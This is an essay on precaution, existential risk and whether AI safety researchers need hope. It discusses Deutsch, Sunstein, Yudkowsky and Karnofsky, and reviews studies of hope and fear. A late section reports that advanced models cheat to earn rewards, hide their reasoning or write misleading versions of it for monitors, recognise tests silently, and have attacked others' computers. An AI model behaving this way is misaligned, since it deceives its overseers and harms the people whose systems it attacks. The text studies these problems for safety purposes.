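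Jonas's politics are harder to defend. He suggested that tyranny and a "noble lie" might be necessary to halt an ecological crisis, and critics have called him an eco-authoritarian. One sympathetic reading is that he meant these suggestions, too, to frighten people into changing voluntarily before events forced them to. On Deutsch's account, a government that silenced its critics would lose its means of finding out that its fears were exaggerated or its remedies harmful.

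### Trial and error needs survivors

The best argument for treating humanity's survival as a special case is that Deutsch relies on learning by trial and error, which requires someone to survive the error. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build a stronger one, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

Small risks also add up, even if each may look like a good bet on its own. If each new technology carries an independent chance r of ruin, meaning a disaster from which nobody recovers, the chance of surviving n technologies is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a 1% risk per technology, a society has a 99% chance of surviving the first, about a 50% chance of surviving 69, and about a 37% chance of surviving 100.

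| Chance of ruin per trial | Survives 10 trials | Survives 100 trials | Survives 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Stays at 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Starts at 1% and halves after every ten trials | 90% | 82% | 82% |

Making each trial ten times safer lets people run about ten times as many trials for the same overall risk, but any fixed risk makes ruin almost certain in the end. If people instead learn enough to halve the risk after every ten trials, nearly all the danger comes early, and the chance of surviving levels off at about 82% however many trials follow. The argument from ruin therefore shows that people can keep experimenting indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough, not that they should stop.

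Deutsch could fairly object to the 1%, since he accepts probabilities only for truly random processes, and no known process of that kind generates this risk. But the argument depends on whether people can learn about a fatal danger without suffering it, through theory, small-scale tests and lesser accidents, not on the exact figure. A clean record alone teaches them little, because even at a 1% risk per trial, a society has an 82% chance of getting through twenty trials without a disaster, and it could easily mistake that record for proof of safety.

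Irreversible harm that falls short of ruin can also justify waiting, even when the odds favour going ahead. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later when they do not know how large or how likely it is. Suppose a new chemical has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 10% chance of doing permanent damage worth 500. Releasing it now has an expected value of 90 − 50 = 40, so a regulator might reasonably approve it.

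Now suppose that a year of testing would cost 10, including the benefits lost in the meantime. If the tests were certain to reveal any danger, the regulator would release the chemical only if it was safe, and waiting would be worth 90 − 10 = 80. If the tests had an even chance of catching a dangerous chemical, waiting would be worth 55. If they could reveal nothing, waiting would be worth 30, and the regulator should release the chemical at once. There would also be little reason to wait if people could cheaply undo the damage, since they could learn from using the chemical.

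A regulator who expects the chemical to be safe can therefore still have good reason to delay it. But the delay helps only if someone uses it to learn more about the chemical, so this kind of precaution relies on new knowledge as much as Deutsch's optimism does.

### When every option carries a risk

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, so Sunstein's objection that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option still applies. An agency that keeps a new drug off the market for fear of side effects leaves patients untreated. Sunstein does accept that precautions can make sense, including heavy spending to guard against a small chance of disaster.

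Sunstein argues that so many people find guidance in a principle that forbids everything because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they give more weight to the harm a technology might do than to the benefits they would forgo without it. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. They worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about ones that don't, such as heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, and they overlook the new risks a regulation can create.

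These biases may explain why precaution seems to favor one course of action, but they do not show that the course is wrong. Sometimes one option carries nearly all the danger. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy so that companies need to drill fewer offshore oil wells. Drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible harm, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk.

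The philosopher Rupert Read makes a similar reply in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. Someone who stayed at home forever to avoid traffic would not be taking precautions, he argues, because lack of exercise is dangerous too, so people have to consider what is cautious on balance. Read also restricts the precautionary principle to threats that could be indefinitely bad and are a real possibility, not just a logical one. Within those limits, he thinks ignorance strengthens the case for precaution. If climate models are unreliable, as sceptics claim, warming may be much worse than predicted as well as much milder.

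Read's argument applies to cases with a fairly small benefit and an open-ended harm. Pumping ever more greenhouse gas into the air may fit that description, but a technology that could cure most diseases does not. For such a technology, uncertainty makes the best case better as well as the worst case worse, so uncertainty alone does not favour caution. A better reason for caution is that people can often still obtain a missed benefit later, unless humanity goes extinct. This reason weakens the longer the delay lasts, and people who die during the delay never receive the benefit.

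Sunstein later defended a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which supports special precautions against worst cases on three grounds. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. Politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits. Risk, where people know the probabilities, also differs from uncertainty, where they do not. The principle's best-known critic is therefore closer to its more careful defenders than the word "paralyzing" suggests.

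The narrower rule, which concerns irreversible harm, still needs judgement. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The rule therefore has to specify how much harm must be at stake for it to apply.

Sometimes both acting and not acting risk catastrophe. Deutsch told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) is essential, and he ranked it ahead of cutting carbon dioxide emissions. Someone who fears irreversible damage from geoengineering and someone who fears catastrophic warming without it could both appeal to the same precautionary principle. They would have to compare the two dangers, and the principle provides no way to do that.

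### Whether knowledge arrives in time

In October 2015 Deutsch debated these questions in London with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. In RSA's *Optimism, Knowledge and the Future of Enlightenment*, the event's organisers contrasted the eighteenth century's confidence that knowledge could improve the world with a new emphasis on the dangers it brings. organism.earth's *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015) describes Deutsch as arguing that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks.

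Deutsch and Rees both think that technology can solve enormous problems and that civilisation could fail. Deutsch would count bad politics as one more case of insufficient knowledge, since he believes that people can make progress in morality and in designing institutions as well as in science. But this does not answer Rees's worry that governments will not learn what they need to know before they need it. Deutsch's own explanation of failure includes the words "in time", and he and Rees disagree mostly about how much time there is.

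In another talk at the RSA, Rees argued that the world is now so interconnected that a collapse anywhere would become a global catastrophe. When the progress that Deutsch admires in Athens and Florence ended, other societies survived and could begin again, but a global collapse might leave nobody able to do so.

More science will not always help either. In a lecture published by the UK Parliament, Rees said that people who accept the same findings about climate change still disagree about what to do, because they differ over economics and over how much they owe to future generations. Deutsch would answer that people can make progress on those questions too by reasoning about them, but they would have to do so while the climate is already changing.

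The question then is whether people develop defences before, or soon after, they develop the means of destruction. Deutsch himself has reasoned this way, telling Walker that because what he calls Enlightenment countries hold nuclear weapons, the world has gained "decades of leeway" to deal with hostile states. He added that building such weapons takes a much smaller share of a country's wealth than it did in 1944, and that the cost will keep falling. The extreme of that trend is what the scientist Michael Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause mass destruction.

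Suppose a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 82%. If a government slowed all research to half speed, both inventions would arrive later, but the gap between them would grow to twenty years and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall to about 67%. If it instead delayed only the dangerous technology by ten years, the gap would disappear. Slowing all research can therefore make a society less safe, much as Deutsch fears, but selective caution can make it safer. In his talk at the RSA, Rees proposed being selective in this way, by changing the priorities of the world's technological effort to minimise new hazards.

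A general slowdown also gives governments more time to adapt to each discovery, an advantage this calculation leaves out. If politics is the main weakness, as Rees believes, the extra time could lower the yearly danger. To make up for the longer gap, the extra time would have to cut that danger roughly in half.

Selective caution is difficult too, because somebody must judge which research is dangerous before anyone has done it. In 2023 Deutsch told Walker that a safety researcher for artificial general intelligence, AI that could think as creatively as a person, was like a safety researcher for starships. He argued that nobody could study the dangers of either technology because nobody knew how it would work. He was right that people cannot design a defence against a machine they know nothing about, but they often know something about a danger long before they understand it fully. In his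 own example, scientists knew in 1900 that radioactive matter contained a great deal of energy, 45 years before anyone used an atomic bomb. They knew too little to design controls, but enough to justify asking what people might do with the energy.

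## Whether AI safety work needs hope

AI safety researchers are trying to prevent a disaster before anyone fully understands the machines that might cause it, and some of the best-known expect to fail. In the simple model, the gloomy but active person had good reason to try despite poor odds. The model doesn't cover whether people who believe the odds are that poor will keep working for years, or whether others will join them or fund the work.

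### What hope might do for the field

Hope may draw people into AI safety work, and they need not expect a good outcome to feel it. In a 2026 podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to tackle global problems, host Luisa Rodriguez recalled feeling a "high" when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She had learned of pressing problems that few people were tracking and that "plausibly could get a lot better". Her guest, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, thought the feeling was common and attributed it partly to the attraction of special knowledge about the fate of the world.

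Hope for one method can make it harder to change course later. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest groups, shifted from technical research towards policy and public communication. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether its staff could adapt, since MIRI may have hired them partly for their "optimism about solving alignment".

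Hope may also help people persist through failed projects. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that apparent failure and apparent success are both weak evidence about real progress in this field. Its example is the American planners of the Vietnam War, whose statistics improved while they were losing. A small calculation supports part of the argument. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of working in a promising line of research and a 1% chance in a hopeless one. Ten failures in a row will happen 35% of the time in the promising line and 90% of the time in the hopeless one. A researcher who initially thought her line was equally likely to be either kind should still see a 28% chance that it is promising after ten failures. After three failures, that chance would be 43%. Hope could keep her from quitting too early, but it could also keep her there after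 a hundred failures, when she should quit.

Donors also need a reason to give. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone from MIRI conceded that its past work gave outsiders little help in judging its plans, because it intended to do things it had never tried before. The best available evidence was a recent book, which had also been a new kind of project for MIRI. A more optimistic forecast for humanity would not have solved this problem, since donors want to know what their money will change.

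Finally, a group that treats success as possible can plan for it. If researchers learn to make a powerful AI system safe, somebody will have to decide quickly what to do with it and how to stop careless developers elsewhere. People who have ruled out success are unlikely to have prepared for these decisions.

### Burnout and morale

The evidence on morale is thin. The best comes from a survey, which Greenberg described in the same episode, of people who work on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had been in their field for less than ten years. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but the median respondent picked six psychological difficulties from a list, and 52% said such difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness.

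*Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a 2026 forum post, gives more of the figures. One reader compared them with figures for early-career academics, which an AI model had found for him in several studies.

| | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had imposter thoughts frequently |
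| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% severely lonely, during the Covid-19 pandemic |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% and 26.5% had symptoms of depression, in two studies |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% considered leaving because of mental health |

The academic studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the strain comes from ordinary features of competitive work. Another reader objected that AI safety is better funded than academia and lacks its insecure jobs, and that the comparison might underrate the burden of thinking about catastrophe. A later commenter replied that many AI safety jobs are insecure too. By one estimate, self-described AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected research fellowships to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026,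 many of them lasting only a few months. The survey cannot show how much of the strain comes from competitive work and how much from thinking about catastrophe.

Burnout, at 59%, was twice as common as hopelessness or depression. Most respondents who were struggling seem to have been working too much rather than losing hope. But the survey would have missed people who lost hope and left the field, and its main questions were about psychological difficulties, not how likely respondents thought success was. Nobody appears to have followed safety researchers over several years to see whether the hopeful ones stay longer.

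First-hand accounts are consistent with the survey but add little to it. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes "a fair amount of burnout", observed during the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a workplace that many safety organisations share. Therapists who treat people in the field told Rodriguez that the early high can give way to a constant, low-level state of emergency, in which people check the news compulsively and feel unable to stop working. Greenberg compared people in this state to athletes who train at full effort every day and injure themselves. If he is right, rest may do as much as hope to lower the yearly chance of giving up, and the value of a ten-year project depends heavily on that chance.

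### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

The strongest case that safety work can do without hope is a blog post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published on 1 April 2022. In it, he announced that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title and a closing answer about April Fool's Day were jokes, but he meant the rest. He argued that nobody had a workable plan for aligning AI much smarter than people, that companies would ignore any warnings, and that humanity would almost certainly die as a result.

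Yudkowsky did not tell anyone to stop working. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds*, a short restatement by a reader, describes three ways to keep going when humanity's survival seems out of reach. People could change their psychology so that long odds no longer discouraged them, which few manage. They could come to believe that something they can do would make survival likely, which the restatement calls "hope", though it is closer to conditional optimism. Or, as Yudkowsky proposed, they could change their goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival.

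The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If p is the chance of survival, the log odds are

log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity in bits, with each doubling of the odds adding one bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Percentage points gained | Odds before and after | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1:999 to 1:499 | 1.0 bit |
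| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1:99 to 1:49 | 1.0 bit |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1.0 bit |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 1:1 to 1.04:1 | 0.06 bits |

Going from 1% to 2% therefore earns as much dignity as going from 50% to 67%, although the second change saves about seventeen times as many lives on average. Log odds would be a very bad measure of what an improvement is worth, but they make more sense as a way of sharing credit among people whose work adds up. If seven separate pieces of work each double the odds, starting from a 1% chance of survival, the chance rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39% and finally 56%. The last piece adds seventeen points and the first adds one only because of their order. Leaving out any one of them would lower the final chance from 56% to 39%, so someone who does the first piece has no reason to think she wasted her time, even though she sees the chance rise by only one point.

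Measuring the chance of survival in bits of log odds can mislead people about gambles. Suppose the chance is 2%, and a scheme is equally likely to raise it to 8% or cut it to 0.1%. The scheme would double the overall chance of survival, to about 4%. But it gains 2.1 bits if it works and loses 4.3 if it fails, so anyone who averaged the bits would turn it down. People can avoid this error by calculating the overall chance before converting it to log odds.

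Yudkowsky would distrust most bold schemes because he thinks their inventors greatly overrate the chances of success. He was especially critical of the argument that people should act as if such a scheme will work because, if it can't, everyone will die whatever people do. People who reason this way usually make another convenient assumption each time they meet an unwelcome fact. Five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, have only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all being true, so the resulting plans suit a world that almost certainly does not exist. He also rejected lying to keep people's spirits up, since nobody could coordinate with people whose word couldn't be trusted.

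Yudkowsky allowed that his picture of the problem might be wrong in some helpful way, but he thought only people who had kept seeing their situation clearly would be able to take advantage of that. He wanted survival and did not quite rule it out, so he met both conditions of the standard account of hope. But he advised against dwelling on the possibility of survival. On Chignell's view, that amounts to giving up hope for survival while keeping efficacy.

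His own experience casts some doubt on the idea that a new goal can fully replace the old one. Although he is the best-known advocate of working without hope, he wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. This may have been a sensible response to the odds, since the same amount of progress adds far more to the chance of survival when that chance is 50% than when it is 1%.

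Readers reacted to Yudkowsky's post in opposite ways. One wrote that it had made him realise the experts had no solution, so he had decided to work on alignment himself. Another said it had reduced him to tears. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, granted both the bleak forecast and the aim of raising the log odds, but found the slogan "demotivating and depressing". In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win, and a player who is behind tries to be ready for one. Ladish recommends much the same behaviour as Yudkowsky but directs attention to the ways of winning. If that keeps more people working, Ladish's slogan is better even by Yudkowsky's own measure.

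### Karnofsky's "Success without dignity"

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied the following year in *Success without dignity* (2023). He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He compared a flawed set of safety measures to a bed net with holes, which may still prevent malaria. He wrote that most successful human ventures look like a mess from close up, and gave the eradication of smallpox as an example.

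He imagined success in two stages. In the first, developers would build AI systems of roughly human ability, which might prove easy or very hard to align. Fairly simple precautions could help. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems were dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could also attack their own systems to expose hidden faults. If this worked, safe systems might greatly outnumber unsafe ones. That would matter in the second stage, when somebody careless or malicious tried to build something worse. By then the safe systems could be doing safety research on a large scale and fixing weaknesses in computer security. They might also help researchers demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments imposed strict controls.

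Karnofsky insisted that he was not telling anyone to relax. He thought events could still go many different ways, which is when extra effort counts most. Work that doubles the odds of survival raises a 10% chance to about 18%, but a 0.1% chance only to 0.2%, so the same work saves about eighty times as many lives on average if Karnofsky is right about the current odds. Both men's figures favour doing the work, but Karnofsky's justify much larger sacrifices.

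Views about humanity's chances also affect which jobs seem worth doing. Karnofsky described a common attitude that only a miracle can save humanity, so nothing matters except gaining time and finding brilliant people with unexpected ideas. He suspected that this view suited people who disliked dull tasks such as dealing with regulators and the press. If every small improvement helps, those tasks matter too. They would also count under Yudkowsky's scoring rule if they improved humanity's chances.

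The weak point in Karnofsky's argument is its starting assumption that, without strong arguments for doom, people should presume that luck might be enough. A reader commenting on *Success without dignity* replied that the inventors of revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the consequences, and gave social media as an example. On this view, a good outcome requires a level of control over technology that people have never had, and luck is unlikely to supply it. The objection supports some pessimism but not near-certain doom, which the reader did not claim.

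Karnofsky, who wrote the best-known hopeful reply to Yudkowsky, did not think he needed the hope himself. He added in a footnote that his estimates of his own chances of survival swung widely without much affecting his daily life, and that he would be at least as happy doing work that assumed a "doomer" view of the world.

Yudkowsky, a pessimist, and Karnofsky, a relative optimist, have both since put more weight on practical action, without having to agree about the odds. MIRI kept its bleak forecast but stopped treating its own efforts as a matter of dignity alone. Its *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* defends speaking bluntly about extinction as having "the best chance of real success", and in 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published a book calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Karnofsky moved to Anthropic. In October 2025 he gave an interview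 on "dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer", which appears in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Rob Wiblin*. According to its introduction, safety work had for years mostly meant theorising about alignment or trying to make other people care.

### Philosophers on long odds

Yudkowsky's warning against acting as if a plan will work conflicts with a well-known defence of hope. In "Hope and Its Place in Mind" (2004), Philip Pettit observed that a person's estimate of her chances can rise and fall with every piece of news. If her effort follows that estimate, she may never finish anything difficult. Pettit thought hope gives her a kind of resolve. She sets the changing estimate aside and acts on the firmer assumption that the outcome she wants has a good chance.

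Holding an estimate of the odds fixed would steady a safety researcher, who may read of a breakthrough and an escaped AI agent in the same week. But it is dangerous for anyone who also has to judge whether a system is safe, as Clifford's shipowner showed when he talked himself out of his doubts and sent an unsound ship to sea. The researcher can get most of the benefit by keeping her plan fixed instead of her estimate. She might commit to a project for a year, keep an honest record of the odds in the meantime, and wait until the end of the year to decide whether to continue.

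Luc Bovens argued in "The Value of Hope" (1999) that hoping involves spending time picturing the outcome one wants. He thought this could help people who are too afraid of risk to accept a good gamble. Picturing an outcome may also help them discover what they value in it and notice other ways to get that. But picturing an outcome often and vividly can make it seem more likely than it is.

In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin described two patients who join an early trial of a cancer drug. Both want to be cured, and both know that the chance is below 1%. One joins mainly to help future patients. The other hopes to be the exception, and says that this hope keeps her going. Martin explains that the hopeful patient treats her desire for a cure as a good reason to imagine it and make plans around it, and regards the small chance as enough to permit this. She doesn't need to raise her estimate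 of the chance, and she can keep a second plan in case the drug fails. The first patient doesn't rely on hope for a cure. His motive resembles the one Yudkowsky recommended, since he values what his effort contributes even if he does not live to benefit.

In *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), which is mainly about climate change, the Dutch philosopher Mara van der Lugt argues that pessimists need not be fatalists, because they can expect the worst and still think the future is open. She thinks activists do better to base their commitment on the value of what they are defending than on the prospect of winning, since people who were promised victory may give up when it doesn't come. This protects well against disappointment but gives less help in choosing what to do. Someone who works for a cause whatever the results could spend ten years on a useless project, so activists still need some estimate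 of which efforts change the outcome.

### Changing plans in late 2026

In November 2026, disagreements of this kind divided the staff of the two leading AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. These models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

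Both groups have hope, but in different remedies. The second group would not ask their employer to stop training unless they thought that it might agree and that stopping would help. The sources were anonymous, and Mills did not report how many people took each side, so we can't infer the general mood from the article. It does show that some employees doubted that others were willing to act, since they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

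The report also weakens one of Karnofsky's reasons for optimism. In 2023 he thought it was a good sign that the most capable models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). He guessed that this would change for the worse, and it has. According to Mills, reinforcement learning now drives much of the rapid progress, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn their rewards. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

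OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Six days later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause partly met the first group's concerns but fell short of what the second group wanted, because a company can pause releases and continue training, and Anthropic had told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

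A few days afterwards, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer, explained how it had revised its hopes. For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts people could understand and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved hard to reach, and partial answers had become urgent. Monitors had relied on reading the reasoning that models write out, but newer models can solve more problems without writing it down. The company also had to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers.

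One of the team's newer tools shows what a more modest aim can achieve. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Applying the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had identified a situation as a test without mentioning it. The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true ones, so the researchers had to check the findings by other means.

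The team dropped a goal it had pursued for years but kept working, and it did not need to persuade itself that the old goal was still close. This looks much like what Bovens described. People who had wanted a complete explanation partly for safety found other ways to make models safer. With nearer goals, researchers also get quicker evidence of whether they are making progress, which may help morale, although the forum essay's warning about misleading signs of progress applies here too.

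It is less clear whether the team was right to choose a smaller goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, another of the field's leading teams, had explained a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Yet Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the AI company Goodfire, reports that the outlook may be far better than he had feared. Many researchers had concluded that networks mix unrelated ideas together. He traces much of the apparent mixing in a well-known early image model to faults in its design and to weak research tools. Almost none of the units in that model's last layer had made sense to researchers, but after ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of them did. He calls this a working hypothesis, and understanding single units is still far from explaining a whole network. If it holds up, the two larger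 teams may have given up on a full explanation just as it was becoming possible.

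## What studies find about hope, fear and action

Psychologists have tested the effects of hope mostly on members of the public, and mostly in relation to climate change. Like AI risk, climate change is a large and uncertain danger that no one can remove alone, and campaigners disagree about whether to frighten people or encourage them. Fewer experiments deal with AI itself. Laboratory studies examine more closely how optimism affects effort.

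### What hopeful people are hopeful about

*Hopium or empowering hope?*, a meta-analysis by Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, pooled the results of 46 studies, the earliest from 2010. "Engagement" included anything from seeking information about climate change to supporting a carbon policy or cutting one's own emissions. In studies that only measured how hopeful people were, the average correlation between hope and engagement was r = 0.18.

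The number r runs from −1 to 1. It is 0 if people's hope doesn't help predict their engagement, and 1 if engagement always rises with hope at a constant rate. Suppose researchers divide people into a more hopeful half and a less hopeful half. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 56% of the more hopeful half would be more engaged than the typical person when r = 0.18, compared with 50% when r = 0.

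This average conceals large differences between kinds of hope. The last column below converts each correlation in the same way.

| What people felt hopeful about | r | Share of the more hopeful half who are more engaged than the typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Taking action, alone or with others | 0.40 | 63% |
| A message they had just seen | 0.26 | 58% |
| A goal or a solution | 0.25 | 58% |
| Life in general | 0.20 | 56% |
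| Climate change in general | 0.13 | 54% |
| Climate change not being a serious problem | −0.40 | 37% |

People who are hopeful because they think action can help tend to be more engaged, while those who are hopeful because they deny the problem tend to be less engaged, to the same degree. In Hansson's example of the dying lake, someone with the first kind of hope thinks the lake will recover if people treat it, and someone with the second thinks it will recover anyway. A survey that asks only "How hopeful are you about climate change?" mixes the two kinds, which may be why the answers predict so little.

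None of these correlations shows that hope affects engagement. The purely correlational studies all measured hope and engagement at a single moment, so engagement could be producing the hope. Someone who joins a campaign may become hopeful because she has met other people who care. A third factor, such as having politically active friends, may also produce both. Asking people how hopeful they feel when they think of acting may partly measure whether they already intend to act. The negative correlation has an even simpler explanation. Someone who thinks climate change is trivial sees no reason to act, whether or not she feels hopeful.

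The results also varied widely between studies. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim calculated that a new, similar study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.36 to 0.63.

### Attempts to create hope

Experiments avoid most of these problems by giving hopeful messages to some people and not others, usually at random. The meta-analysis included 24 such studies, which tried 33 ways of raising hope. On average, these increased engagement by d = 0.08, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who received the hopeful message would be more engaged than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. An experiment would need roughly 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

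The most common approach was to persuade people that society could deal with climate change, using news of recent policies, descriptions of solar panels or pictures of climate marches. Twelve such messages had an average effect of 0.05, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Two other messages explained how the reader personally could help, for instance by saying that a government agency would probably take ordinary citizens' comments into account. These averaged 0.18. The largest effect, 0.49, came from two longer experiences, a training programme and a computer simulation.

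We would expect this order if people act because they think their own effort makes a difference. But the top of the list is based on four tests. The effect of the two personal messages fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Researchers seem to have tested the two longer experiences without a control group, by comparing participants before and after. Long courses also teach skills and introduce people to one another, and either could increase engagement even if hope had no effect.

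There is a more direct reason to doubt that hope increased engagement. The messages made people more hopeful, by 0.31 on average. If hope drove engagement, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most, but this pattern appeared only when the analysis included one unusual study. A good message may cheer people up and, separately, show them what to do.

Three messages about how environmental conditions could stay as they were if people took action may have reduced engagement, with an effect of just under −0.2. The researchers had to compare them with messages about severe losses if people did nothing, so the result may mean that the loss messages increased engagement rather than that the reassuring ones reduced it.

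Almost all of these 24 experiments measured engagement straight after the message, and only three measured it again later. They therefore provide very little evidence on whether hope helps people persist, the benefit that matters most for a ten-year project.

### Good news, fear and dread

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether hopeful news of this kind would encourage people to do more. The 431 participants received an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk and less distressed than the pessimistic one did, and it motivated them less to help reduce emissions. It also did not strengthen their belief that effort would help.

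In the model of effort, this good news raised the chance of success without the reader's help and left the value of her help unchanged, which is likely to make her complacent. But the key comparison was between good news and bad news, so part of the gap may reflect bad news motivating people. In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions were much more closely linked than hope to both motivation and feelings of efficacy. This casts some doubt on the common assumption that distress makes people feel helpless.

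Gradidge (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, analysed answers from 418 people in Britain who rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. Support for climate policies such as carbon taxes was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. Hope made no detectable difference.

Participants could also complete up to eight pages of a deliberately tedious number-spotting exercise, and the researchers would have a tree planted for each page they finished. None of the ten emotions predicted how many pages people completed.

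Gradidge did not report any measure of efficacy, so the study can't show that dread is fear without efficacy, or that frightened people act when they can see a way out. The finding itself is also fragile. The analysis tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and at a 5% threshold, thirty tests would produce one or two "significant" results on average by chance alone. This study found two. Fear and dread also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Participants rated their emotions at the end of the survey, after the climate questions, and they rated their general mood, not their feelings about the climate.

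The answers came from a much larger international project, which tested eleven psychological interventions on 59,440 people. According to Gradidge, only a few had any effect, the effects were small, and none carried over into behaviour. One of those few was meant to provoke negative emotions. Neither hope nor fear has yet proved a powerful way to get the general public to act on climate change.

### Articles about the danger of AI

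The most direct test of hope and fear about AI is an experiment Johanna Roniger ran in 2023 for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article, all explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. The fearful article dealt only with the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

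The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers rated the existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one, and it would probably have had a larger effect if they had believed it more. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. People who felt more fearful after reading were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt more hopeful were less likely to.

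Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles increased support. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and this belief and the article's greater credibility explained at least part of its effect. Support for regulation was associated with fear rather than hope, so feeling hopeful did not seem to be the reason.

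An article can alarm people and still leave them unsure that anything would help, while a calmer one that describes a remedy can gain as much support. Believing that the danger is serious and believing that something would help both appear to matter, as the model of effort implies. Support for a pause may depend more on fear because people see a pause as an emergency measure, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

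The hopeful and fearful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information about AI risk or talk about it within six months. Any strong feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, seemed to have this effect.

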